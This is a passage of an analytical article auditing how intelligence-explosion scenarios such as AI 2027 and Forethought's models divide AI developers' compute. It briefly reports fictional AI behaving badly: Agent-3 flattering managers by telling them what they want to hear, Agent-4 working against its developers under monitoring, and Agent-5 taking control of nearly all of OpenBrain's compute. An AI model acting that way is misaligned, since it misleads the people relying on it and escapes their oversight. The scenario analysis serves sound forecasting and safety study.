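# How intelligence-explosion scenarios divide AI developers' compute between research, experiments, training and customers

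## What a compute budget is and what the scenarios use it for

Companies that develop AI models depend on large stocks of specialised chips. Compute is the processing capacity of those chips, and a compute budget is the division of one developer's compute among its uses, in shares that sum to 100%. Developers have long had to choose between training the next model and serving the current one to customers. If a developer's AI can do the work of its research staff, the developer must also decide how many chips should run it and how many to leave for everything else.

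How a developer divides its compute matters most in scenarios where AI speeds up its own development, because the pace depends on how many AI researchers the developer can run and how many experiments they can carry out, and both take chips. Some authors publish the division they assume, while others leave it inside a definition or a constant in an equation, where few readers would look for it.

### The uses of compute

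*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's month-by-month story of AI development, *AI 2027*, sorts a leading developer's compute into six uses. Dean estimates that the largest use in 2024 was training runs, which produce or update the main models and have two phases.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". For the most powerful models, this phase can occupy large data centres for several months, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note in the research organisation Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Post-training then turns this predictor into a useful assistant or worker. For example, the model might write a short program, a test checks whether it runs correctly, and the training software adjusts the model to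 make successful attempts more likely.

Synthetic data generation means having a model write training material for later models. A model could write sixteen answers to one algebra problem, and a checking program could discard fifteen, leaving one for the training data. Dean guesses that in 2024 OpenAI had its GPT-4o model generate about sixteen tokens (words or pieces of words) for every one it kept.

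Research experiments test ideas for better algorithms, separately from the main training runs. For example, a team with a new training recipe trains one small model with the old recipe and another with the new one, then compares them. Research automation is the compute that runs AI systems on the developer's own research. When an experiment crashes overnight, for instance, an engineer can have the company's model read the logs and repair the code.

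External deployment uses chips to run models for customers outside the company, for example when someone asks a chatbot to write a letter. In monitoring, a cheaper model reads what other models receive and write and flags anything suspicious. Dean assumed that the checker costs about a tenth as much to run as the models it checks and reads roughly half of their traffic.

Authors define these uses differently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separate out only the final run that produces a released model. They group the training of unreleased models with experiments and synthetic data, as part of the exploration that comes before the final run. Dean's category for training runs is broader and includes attempts to scale up to the next generation. Two authors can therefore report very different shares for "training" even if they agree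 on how all the compute was used.

### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Developers use chips of several makes and ages, so Dean counts them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip that performs six times as many operations per second counts as six H100e. Dean leaves out chips less than about a quarter as efficient as the H100.

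A stock of chips converts into a quantity of work. Dean put OpenAI's average stock in 2024 at 250,000 H100e. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, and Dean assumed that chips achieve 30% of their peak in practice:

250,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> × 0.3 ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations

Dean rounds this to 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. A share of the budget can refer to either quantity, the chips or the operations.

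One unit can cover nearly all the uses because they rely on the same arithmetic. Training a model and running it both consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and that work splits easily across many processors. A developer can train a model on a set of chips and then run it on the same chips. Training takes far more compute than running one copy, so those chips can run a very large number of copies (instances of the model working in parallel). Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards, each producing about ten words per second.

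Compute is not perfectly interchangeable between uses. To produce each token, a chip has to reload the model and a running record of the text so far, so memory speed limits it more than arithmetic speed. When Dean estimates how many AI researchers a developer can run, he therefore uses memory bandwidth instead of H100e. The in-house chip he imagines for 2027 equals 100 H100s in processing power and 200 in memory bandwidth. Location also matters, because a very large pre-training run needs closely connected chips. Dean doubted that OpenAI could have trained across more than its single cluster of about 100,000 H100s in 2024. Chips in other data centres could still serve customers or run experiments.

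Shares can also be stated in money, a third measure that produces different figures. Denain and Wu warn that experiments keep chips less busy than final training runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. The same spending can therefore buy fewer operations in research than in training.

### The research feedback loop

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid increase in AI capabilities that might follow once AI systems can design and build more capable ones. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed and progress accelerates because AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, which produces better AI that can do more research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another *AI 2027* supplement, concentrates on software because a developer can apply a better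 algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture at scale.

The loop does not have to accelerate. Eth and Davidson show why with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers, and enough papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The model starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. Each later doubling needs more papers because ideas get harder to find, and whether the loop accelerates depends on how many more.

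| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The dividing line is a factor of two, at which the workforce grows exactly as fast as the difficulty. With a factor of three, progress slows down, or "fizzles". With a factor of 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the calculated growth becomes infinite after eight months, though physical limits would prevent this in reality.

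The toy model leaves out experiments. Its chips do nothing except house researchers, so it has no budget to divide. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the missing input back. In their model, AI research takes cognitive labour and research compute, and the labour is

L = H + (A × K<sub>inf</sub>) / c

where H is human labour, K<sub>inf</sub> is the compute that runs AI researchers, c is the compute that one of them needs at the outset, and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, the same chips run twice as many copies. Research compute is a separate quantity, and the developer has to find it in the same stock. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which a researcher at that AI evaluation nonprofit put together in about 15 hours, has the same two inputs.

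Better algorithms also reduce the compute an experiment needs, but assumptions differ about how large a useful experiment must be. Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could learn much from small experiments, and they point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Whitfill and Wu also work through the opposite case, in which a useful experiment has to be close to the size of the newest model. In that case, the number of experiments a developer can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. Better algorithms don't change that ratio, because they increase the effective amount of both equally. Modellers represent the dispute with a substitution parameter, which measures how well AI labour can replace experiment compute.

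The dispute could decide whether the loop accelerates at all. Eth and Davidson measure returns to research by how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if that number is above one. Their best guess was roughly 1 to 4. Because the data came from a period when researchers' compute grew every year, they lowered the guess for a fixed stock of chips to roughly 0.5 to 2, which includes values both below and above one.

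Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month inside a company. Most of the chips are busy with the big new training run. Teams share the rest, and each team does about one small training run a week, with tiny trial runs in between to debug its code. If AI made the coding about 100 times faster, the teams would still have to wait for their experiments to finish and argue about what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland's best guess is that research as a whole would go about five times faster.

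That "five times" is a research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. *AI 2027* explains a multiplier of 1.5 as one week of progress with AI that would have taken 1.5 weeks without. The multiplier takes into account the time that experiments take, but leaves out progress from using more compute, to which *AI 2027* attributes about half of all AI progress. It is relative to the pace of human researchers. If the cost of training a given model halves every year under human researchers, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, but only until the ideas ran short.

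The multiplier differs from coding uplift, which covers only the speed-up of software engineers. In a 2026 forecast update from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI was already making engineers at AI companies about twice as fast. The multiplier for research as a whole would be lower, for the same reason that 100 shrinks to five.

### The works and how to audit them

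*AI 2027*, released in April 2025 through the nonprofit AI Futures Project, is a story with numbers attached. It follows a fictional leading AI developer, OpenBrain, to two alternative endings. Its authors are Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI policy group; and Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it livelier. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they aimed for the most plausible story possible at that level of detail, and granted that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later.

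In his supplement, Dean calls his forecasts of chip production and of who will own the chips uncertain but informed. But he calls his division of the developer's chips among their uses, which is the part an auditor needs, "a best guess not an informed forecast".

Forethought's papers are arguments built around equations. Eth and Davidson wrote the one from March 2025. In August, Davidson and Tom Houlden published *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a simulation that starts when AI has fully automated AI research and holds compute constant. They estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but they say they have little faith in the specific numbers.

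The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is also a set of equations, and it produces dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding. The authors say that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One of their 2026 revisions made the model explicitly simulate the leading developer's training run, because a developer has to train a model before benefiting from better software. This lowered the estimated probability of very fast take-offs.

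The first step in auditing any of these works is to find its compute shares. Dean lists his in a table, which for late 2027 gives about 6% of compute to running AI researchers and 35% to their experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland include a share in their definition of a "superhuman coder", an AI that the company could run on 5% of its compute as 30 agents per human researcher, each 30 times as fast as its best coder. Davidson and Houlden's simulation makes cognitive labour proportional to the level of software, and the share of chips that runs the AI researchers is included in the constant of proportionality.

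To interpret a share of compute, the auditor converts it into a workforce, meaning a number of AI copies working at a certain speed. The auditor can then compare the starting shares with what real developers spend, and change them one at a time to see how much the conclusion depends on them. The next step is to add a line that the scenarios don't include, for forecasting and policy analysis. This covers AI work that predicts events or weighs policy options for decision-makers, as opposed to work that improves AI. The chips for it have to come out of another line, so its opportunity cost to the developer is what those chips would have achieved in their best other use.

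## The compute budget in AI 2027, row by row

Dean puts the whole compute budget of *AI 2027* into one table, so an auditor can start from published shares instead of deriving them from an equation. His 2024 column is an estimate for OpenAI, and the later columns are forecasts for a typical leading developer, represented in the story by the fictional OpenBrain. The table below shows four of his seven periods. The last two columns, calculated from his figures, show how many chips each share represents in the final quarter of 2027 and how many times larger that number is than in 2024.

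| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q4 2027 | Chips in Q4 2027 (H100e) | Growth in chips since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 3 million | 30× |
| Synthetic data generation | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% | 3.3 million | 66× |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% | 5.25 million | 525× |
| Research automation | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 0.9 million | 360× |
| External deployment | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% | 1.95 million | 24× |
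| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 0.6 million | 120× |
| Average stock (H100e) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million | 15 million | 60× |

The largest shift is towards experiments, whose share of compute rises by 29 percentage points between 2026 and the end of 2027. The shares for synthetic data, research automation and monitoring rise by two points each. The share for training runs falls by 20 points and the share for customers falls by 15. Training runs still use thirty times as many chips with half their earlier share, because the total stock grows sixtyfold.

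Dean labels these shares a best guess, but two sections of the supplement that he calls informed depend on them. He calculates the number of AI researchers from the 6% share for research automation, and the size of future training runs from the training share, which falls from 40% to 20%. If the right share for research automation were 3% and the rest of the calculation were correct, OpenBrain could run only half as many copies at the same speed as he estimates.

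### Training runs and synthetic data

For 2024, Dean estimates that OpenAI spent about 60% of its training compute on attempts at the next generation of pre-training and 40% on post-training. He supports his estimate that training took 40% of all compute with two workloads: a pre-training run that used 100,000 H100s for four months, and post-training that used the same number for two and a half months. Together they come to 650,000 chip-months (one chip-month is one chip working for a month). OpenAI's average stock of 250,000 chips supplied 3 million chip-months that year, so the two workloads account for only about 22% of the total. Failed or smaller runs could fill the gap, but he doesn't list any.

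The training share shrinks in 2027 because OpenBrain spends the year improving a very large model it pre-trained in 2026 instead of pre-training another. Pre-training falls from 40% of training compute in 2026 to 5% in late 2027, and post-training takes the rest. In the AI Futures Project's story, AI researchers have made algorithms improve about ten times as fast by June 2027, but new chips still arrive at the normal rate. OpenBrain therefore decides against further giant training runs and updates its existing model almost continuously.

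Dean also expects the amount of compute used for training to stay constant during 2027, so its share falls as the stock of chips grows. This is partly for security, since spreading post-training over more data centres would mean copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to more places where a spy could steal them. New chips go to experiments and AI researchers instead. His table fits this only loosely, because training chips rise by 43% between the first and last quarters of 2027, from 2.1 million to 3 million H100e, while the total stock more than doubles.

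Synthetic data keeps its share because post-training needs a supply of practice material. Dean guesses that 50,000 H100s running throughout 2024 produced about 35 trillion usable tokens, mostly from GPT-4o and the rest from an unreleased model that press reports called Orion. He expects the share to grow along with post-training and reach about 30% in 2027. In the table, it peaks at 27% in the first quarter and then falls back to 22%, and he doesn't explain the fall.

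In the story, in March 2027, copies of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model fill three huge data centres and write training data, while two more data centres update the model. If the five sites are the same size, data generation uses one and a half times as much compute as training. In the table for that quarter, it uses slightly less than training, 27% against 30%. The sites may differ in size, so this is weak evidence of a mismatch.

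### Experiments and AI researchers

Dean starts both rows from very small numbers. He assumes that about 10,000 H100s ran research experiments in 2024. For research automation, he imagines OpenAI's staff using early versions of its reasoning models. He checks his guess of about 1,000 H100s by calculating that they would give each of 1,000 employees roughly 16 minutes of generated text a day, which seemed reasonable to him. Those 1,000 H100s are 0.4% of the stock, which he enters in the table as 1%.

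The two rows then diverge. As AI systems take over the work of researchers, labour becomes plentiful and the company lacks the compute to test all the ideas, so an additional chip is worth more in an experiment than in running another AI researcher. Dean therefore raises experiments from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027, and caps research automation at 6% because a higher share would add to a labour surplus and leave fewer chips for experiments.

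If OpenBrain moved six percentage points of its compute from experiments to research automation in the last quarter of 2027, it would have twice as many AI researchers but 17% less compute for experiments. If it moved three points the other way, it would lose half its AI researchers and gain only 9% more experiment compute. Whether either move would be worth making depends on how well labour can replace experiments, an assumption that a later section changes. Dean doesn't calculate the best division. He explains why the share for research automation should stop rising somewhere, but not why it should stop at 6% instead of 3% or 12%.

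The ratio of chips running experiments to chips running AI researchers is easier to compare across scenarios than either share alone. It rises from 1.5 in 2026 to nearly six by the end of 2027. A constant 6% share for AI researchers supports more and faster copies over time, because the stock of chips grows and the models take less compute to run.

### Customers and monitoring

Dean ties external deployment to a published figure more directly than any other row. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Dean scaled this up to an average of about 2 trillion tokens a day, to account for growth during the year and for the text the models read. He calculates that 75,000 H100s could handle that amount at only a tenth of their peak speed. That would be 30% of OpenAI's compute, a little below the 33% in his table.

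He expects the share to hold roughly steady through 2025 and then fall, because internal work becomes more valuable and the company delays releasing its best models, which are so useful for its own research. In the story, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in January 2027, partly to concentrate on research. In July it releases Agent-3-mini, a smaller model that costs a tenth as much to run. The AI Futures Project explains in a note that OpenBrain designed it to keep customers' demand from slowing internal work.

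Customers' compute falls in chips as well as in share in the fourth quarter of 2027. It drops from about 2.2 million H100e in the third quarter (18% of 12 million) to 1.95 million in the fourth (13% of 15 million). No other row loses chips between those quarters, and the loss comes just after OpenBrain has released a product that the story describes as hugely successful. The section on outside customers covers whether the remaining chips could earn the revenue that Dean forecasts.

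For monitoring, Dean uses the rule of thumb described earlier. The checking model uses a tenth as much compute per token as the models it checks, and it reads half of what they read and write, so monitoring takes a twentieth as much compute as the work it covers. Dean adds the shares for external deployment and research automation and divides by 20. For 2024 this gives (33% + 1%) / 20 = 1.7%, which rounds to the 2% in his table.

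For the last quarter of 2027, the rule gives (13% + 6%) / 20, or about 1%, but the table has 4%. The difference is about 450,000 H100e, half as many as run all the AI researchers. He may have extended monitoring to everything the company does internally. Adding synthetic data and experiments to the sum gives (13% + 63%) / 20 = 3.8%, and he mentions that monitoring might widen in later years. He doesn't confirm this, though, and a note in the story supports the lower figure, saying that the checks on Agent-4 in September 2027 use 1% of total compute.

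### The alignment share and the two endings

Below the main rows, Dean also divides internal work between capabilities (making models more able) and alignment (making them pursue the goals their developers intend). Capabilities gets 95% in 2024 and 97% from 2026 onwards, leaving 5% and then 3% for alignment.

The 3% for alignment is a share of internal work, which consists of synthetic data, experiments and research automation, rather than of all the company's compute. Those three rows make up 63% of the budget in the last quarter of 2027, so alignment gets 3% × 63%, or about 1.9% of all compute, which is roughly 280,000 H100e. In 2026, internal work was 30% of the budget, so the same 3% came to only 0.9% of all compute. Alignment's share of the whole budget therefore roughly doubles, although the published figure stays at 3%.

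Dean justifies each of the six main rows but gives no reason for the division between capabilities and alignment. That division is roughly in line with the staffing in the story. Early in 2027, 200 OpenBrain researchers know what Agent-2 can do, of whom 140 work on capabilities and 10 on alignment.

According to a footnote to the table, one figure "spikes" in the slowdown ending, and the alignment share fits that description best. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and government officials decides whether to keep using Agent-4, which shows signs of working against its developers. Dean labels his Q4 column "racing", so it applies only to the ending in which the committee votes to continue.

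In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running under tighter restrictions at first, then shuts it down after further investigation and builds a new series of models, starting with ones whose reasoning humans can read. The AI Futures Project lists changes to training that might make these models safer, including using a larger share of the compute budget for alignment training, "e.g. 40% instead of 1%". The 1% matches neither the 3% nor the 1.9% in the supplement, perhaps because alignment training is only one part of alignment work.

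OpenBrain's stock of chips also grows in that ending. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry, to shut down the most advanced projects of five competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. With two and a half times as many chips, OpenBrain could cut experiments from 35% of its compute budget to 14% and still run as many as before.

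If the 40% refers to the company's whole budget, it comes to 20 million H100e, which is 40% of half the 100 million that Dean forecasts for the world at the end of 2027. Alignment training alone would then use more compute than the racing version of OpenBrain has for all its work. The AI Futures Project gives no other shares for this ending, so readers can't tell which uses shrink to allow the increase.

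The race ending includes numbers of copies, such as 400,000 copies of Agent-5 in November 2027, but no compute shares. By mid-2028, Agent-5 controls nearly all of OpenBrain's compute. The story continues past 2030, but the last budget readers can check is for the end of 2027.

### The June 2027 budget and the missing row

The main story gives enough detail to compare with the table for only one month, June 2027. The AI Futures Project allots 6% of OpenBrain's compute that month to running 250,000 copies of Agent-3, and 25% to experiments. Dean's table also has research automation at 6% throughout 2027. It has experiments at 21% in the second quarter and 28% in the third, so 25% is about right for the end of June. The number of copies fits less well, because Dean's figure for the second quarter is 400,000. But a developer can run fewer copies at higher speed on the same chips, so the two counts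 could still describe the same 6%.

AI 2027 does not describe how the other 69% of the June budget is used. Over the following months, OpenBrain relies increasingly on Agent-3 for strategic decisions, a kind of work that has no row in the table. Agent-3 suggests how the company should allocate its resources, presumably including compute, and advises it on handling the government. Managers are sceptical at first but trust it more as its short-term advice proves good. It is less useful where the results of a decision are hard to judge, because it tends to tell people what they want to hear.

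The use of AI for forecasting and policy analysis grows in both endings of AI 2027. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's chief executive consults a model called Safer-3 on most decisions, and the President consults it on geopolitics. The 400,000 copies running at that point keep finished reports ready on the 100 questions that leaders seem most likely to ask, and can answer an unexpected question 100 times faster than the best human analysts. In the race ending, cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress consult Agent-5 directly.

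None of this work has a compute share. Within the six existing rows, advice to OpenBrain's own managers would probably fall under research automation, and advice to the government under external deployment. But the 6% for research automation is meant for AI research, so including advice there would mix two kinds of work. Each copy preparing a briefing would leave one fewer to write code, unless the share rose. A later section estimates how large a separate row would need to be.

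### Checking the figures against each other

In the full table, the columns for the second and third quarters of 2027 sum to 99%. The missing point is almost certainly due to rounding. In both quarters, Dean's subtotal for internal work is one percentage point higher than the sum of its three rows, and using the subtotal instead of those rows brings each column to 100%.

The same check exposes a more serious problem in the summary at the start of the supplement. Dean allocates 20% each to training runs, external deployment and synthetic data at the end of 2027, and 35% to experiments. Adding the 6% for AI researchers brings the total to 101%, and adding monitoring brings it to 105%. The table gives external deployment 20% in the first quarter of 2027 and 13% at the end of the year. The summary therefore overstates the compute OpenBrain leaves for customers by seven percentage points, or about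 1 million H100e, which is more than the company uses to run all its AI researchers.

AI 2027 gives costs in both its table of compute shares and its section on the company's finances, and the figures differ in every year. The table lists 2027 costs by quarter, and they add up to $120 billion. Dividing each set of costs by the average number of chips helps to show which is more plausible.

| Year | Average chips (H100e) | Cost in the usage table | Cost per H100e | Cost in the finance table | Cost per H100e |
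|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250,000 | $5.4 billion | $21,600 | $6 billion | $24,000 |
| 2025 | 1 million | $12.5 billion | $12,500 | $16 billion | $16,000 |
| 2026 | 4 million | $30 billion | $7,500 | $40 billion | $10,000 |
| 2027 | 10.75 million | $120 billion | $11,200 | $100 billion | $9,300 |

Dean expects compute to become cheaper every year, although more slowly in 2027 because developers will be competing for chips. The finance figures fit that assumption, but in the usage table the cost of one H100e rises by about half in 2027. The finance figures are therefore better for calculations about money, and they also match the story's figure of $40 billion for 2026. The revenue figures for 2026 differ too, at $45 billion in the supplement and $35 billion in the story.

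Rounding errors can also build up as figures pass from one section to the next. In the last quarter of 2027, 6% of 15 million H100e is 0.9 million, but Dean uses 1 million to estimate how many AI researchers the company can run. This makes the workforce about 11% larger than the budget allows, but that error is small compared with the uncertainty in the 6% itself.

The largest error is in a footnote on how OpenBrain trained Agent-4, where the AI Futures Project puts OpenBrain's stock in September 2027 at 100 million H100e. Dean's forecast for the company in that quarter is 12 million, and 100 million is his forecast for the whole world at the end of the year. The story gives OpenBrain 20% of the world's compute a month earlier, so a stock of 100 million would imply 500 million worldwide.

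The mistake affects the timetable. According to the footnote, training Agent-4 to the level of ten human lifetimes of knowledge takes about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, and a large part of the company's chips can do it in around three weeks. With 12 million H100e running at 40% of their peak speed, which is the footnote's own assumption, the calculation is

4 × 10<sup>28</sup> / (12 million × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 14 weeks

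That would occupy every chip OpenBrain has. On the 22% that Dean assigns to training in that quarter, the run would take more than a year. His own forecast for Agent-4 is smaller, about 10<sup>28</sup> operations added to the earlier models between August and December, which fits within his budget. An auditor should use the supplement's figure and treat the three-week run as a mistake.

Real spending can be used to check the size of Dean's budget, but not how he divides it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That is more than either of Dean's figures for the year. He expected the leading developer to use about 10 gigawatts of power by December 2027, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*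 reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. His total therefore looks about right or somewhat low. His 2024 shares are more doubtful, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

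## The budgets built into Forethought's models and the AI Futures Model

Most models of an intelligence explosion have no table like Dean's, so a reader has to work out the division of compute from their equations. The reader can check which quantities stay fixed, which grow, and which uses of compute have no variable.

If a model contains the line "research labour = 50 × software", the 50 depends on how many chips run AI researchers. A developer that gave them twice as many chips would have 100 instead. The line therefore holds the share of compute that goes to AI researchers constant for as long as the model runs, even though chips don't appear in it.

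### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper has a line of this kind. Their simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies the company's research labour by 30 × 30 = 900. They assume that nobody pauses after this point to understand what the AI systems have done, to check that it is safe or to take legal advice. Three equations then describe how software improves:

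dS/dt = a × R<sup>λ</sup> × S<sup>1−β</sup>

R = (bL)<sup>α</sup> × (cC)<sup>1−α</sup>

L = d × S

S is the level of software, and the first equation gives the speed at which it rises. R is the research input, which combines cognitive labour (L) with compute for experiments (C). The letters a, b, c and d are constants that make the model match the rate of progress at the start. Three more numbers determine how the loop behaves, and these are their median values:

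- α = 0.5 is the weight of labour relative to experiments.
- λ = 0.6 represents duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers working side by side achieve less than twice as much.
- β = 0.25 represents how much harder improvements get as software gets better.

Davidson and Houlden keep C constant. L grows only because S grows, and d, like the 50 in the example, never changes, so both shares are fixed. A developer that started with 6% of its chips running AI researchers would still use 6% for them at the end, even if its software had become a million times better. Dean, by contrast, moves chips towards experiments as AI labour becomes plentiful. The three equations have no variables for training runs or customers.

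The paper doesn't give the shares as percentages either. Davidson and Houlden set the 900-fold increase in labour by definition rather than deriving it from a number of chips, so checking whether a developer would have enough chips for it requires a separate calculation.

Drawing on an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, they also suggest that, with a fixed budget of chips, a million-fold rise in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software) could turn 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. The new researchers would also be much more capable. Together they would do 4,000 times as much thinking on the same chips. Experiments would have no more chips than before, so each hour of thought would have 4,000 times less experiment compute behind it, on top of the 900-fold reduction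 when the AI systems replaced the humans. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, which offsets some of this.

### What the fixed budget does to the results

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, varying the uncertain parameters. One of these is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software improves once the AI researchers start work. They drew it from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

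Their equations suggest a higher figure. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by 30<sup>0.3</sup> ≈ 2.8, and having each think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 5.5, for a total of about 15. They chose 8 to be conservative, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

They report results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate, and they assume that software has supplied half of that progress. Three years of overall progress in one year therefore requires software to advance at an average of six times its recent pace. The last column below is a separate calculation, based on their range for the initial speed-up, of how often that speed-up would be enough if the pace then stayed constant.

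| Outcome | Probability in the simulation | Probability from the initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years of progress in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years of progress in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years of progress in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback loop barely changes the probabilities of the one-year outcomes, because some runs accelerate and reach the threshold late, while about as many slow down and miss it. It matters much more for the four-month outcomes, which need a burst of very fast progress. The initial speed-up is therefore the first assumption to check behind the headline figure of about 60%, and it depends on the company having enough chips for 900 times as much labour.

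The fixed budget also affects whether progress accelerates. That depends on whether r, the measure of returns to research that Eth and Davidson used, is above one. Davidson and Houlden reach their median through a chain of adjustments:

1. They start from 1.4, an estimate by Epoch AI for image-recognition software.
2. They double it to 2.8, because better training methods also make models more capable, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after pre-training.
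3. They cut it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow.
4. They cut it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer receive ever larger computers, each with its own easy discoveries.
5. They cut it to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

Steps 3 and 4 follow from the decision to hold compute constant. Without them, the same chain would end at about 2.8. The formula for the pace of progress shows how much that matters:

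time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup>

Here p is λ × α, or 0.3. If r stays at 1.2, software has to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubles. If r stays at 2.8, it takes about five doublings. In the simulation, r falls steadily and reaches zero when software hits a ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden put 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below one about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress slows after that.

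### Spending software gains on faster training

Training runs appear only in a variant of the simulation. If software progress keeps accelerating, a training run of fixed length eventually limits its pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that each time the pace of software progress doubles, the length of a training run has to halve.

The developer uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs. If its methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can train an equally good model in half the time, but that doubling then doesn't improve the model. Davidson and Houlden's rough median is that software efficiency doubles five times for each doubling of the pace of progress, or six times once retraining is included.

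Including retraining hardly changes the results. The probability of three years of progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without, and for ten years of progress it is 19% and 17%. Retraining makes the explosion accelerate more slowly, but it also makes the explosion fade more slowly, because the company can lengthen its training runs again as progress slows. The estimate of the initial speed-up also already accounted for training time.

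Even in this variant, which adds a training run, the company never moves chips from another use into training. A real developer could do that, which would leave fewer chips for experiments or customers.

A second variant starts from today's AI instead of full automation. The boost from AI begins at 10% and grows for five years, while compute doubles 12 times, a 4,096-fold increase (about 5.3-fold a year). Compute determines when the boost arrives but doesn't supply more experiments. The probability of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, which Davidson and Houlden attribute to the higher returns and more distant ceiling they assume in this variant.

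Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. This also implies a compute budget, because if all of those chips run copies, none are left to train the next model.

### The AI Futures Model's three shares

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues let compute grow and describe three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends when AI also matches the best human researcher in research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human contributions.

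Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler model, talked to two of the model's builders and posted a summary of its equations under the announcement. According to his summary, the model divides compute in fixed percentages between training, experiments and automated coders, and each share enters a different equation.

The share for automated coders produces coding labour. The model treats coding as a large number of separate tasks, and the labour on task i is

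G<sub>i</sub> = H<sub>i</sub> + η<sub>i</sub> × K<sub>i</sub>

where H<sub>i</sub> is the work of human coders, K<sub>i</sub> is the compute running AI coders on that task, and η<sub>i</sub> is how much coding each unit of compute does. η<sub>i</sub> is zero until AI becomes capable enough to do the task. The model then combines all the tasks:

coding labour = (average of G<sub>i</sub><sup>−2</sup>)<sup>−1/2</sup>

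The negative exponent gives the most weight to the tasks that get the least work. Suppose coding consists of two equally important tasks, each with one unit of human work. AI learns to do 100 units of the first, and all the humans move to the second, which now gets two units. The ordinary average of 100 and 2 is 51, but the formula gives only 2.8. The model then takes roughly the square root, because many coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so the result is about 1.7 times the original level.

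The experiment share enters the next equation, where K<sub>exp</sub> is experiment compute and J is coding labour after the square root:

experiment throughput = (α × K<sub>exp</sub><sup>0.65ρ</sup> + (1 − α) × J<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

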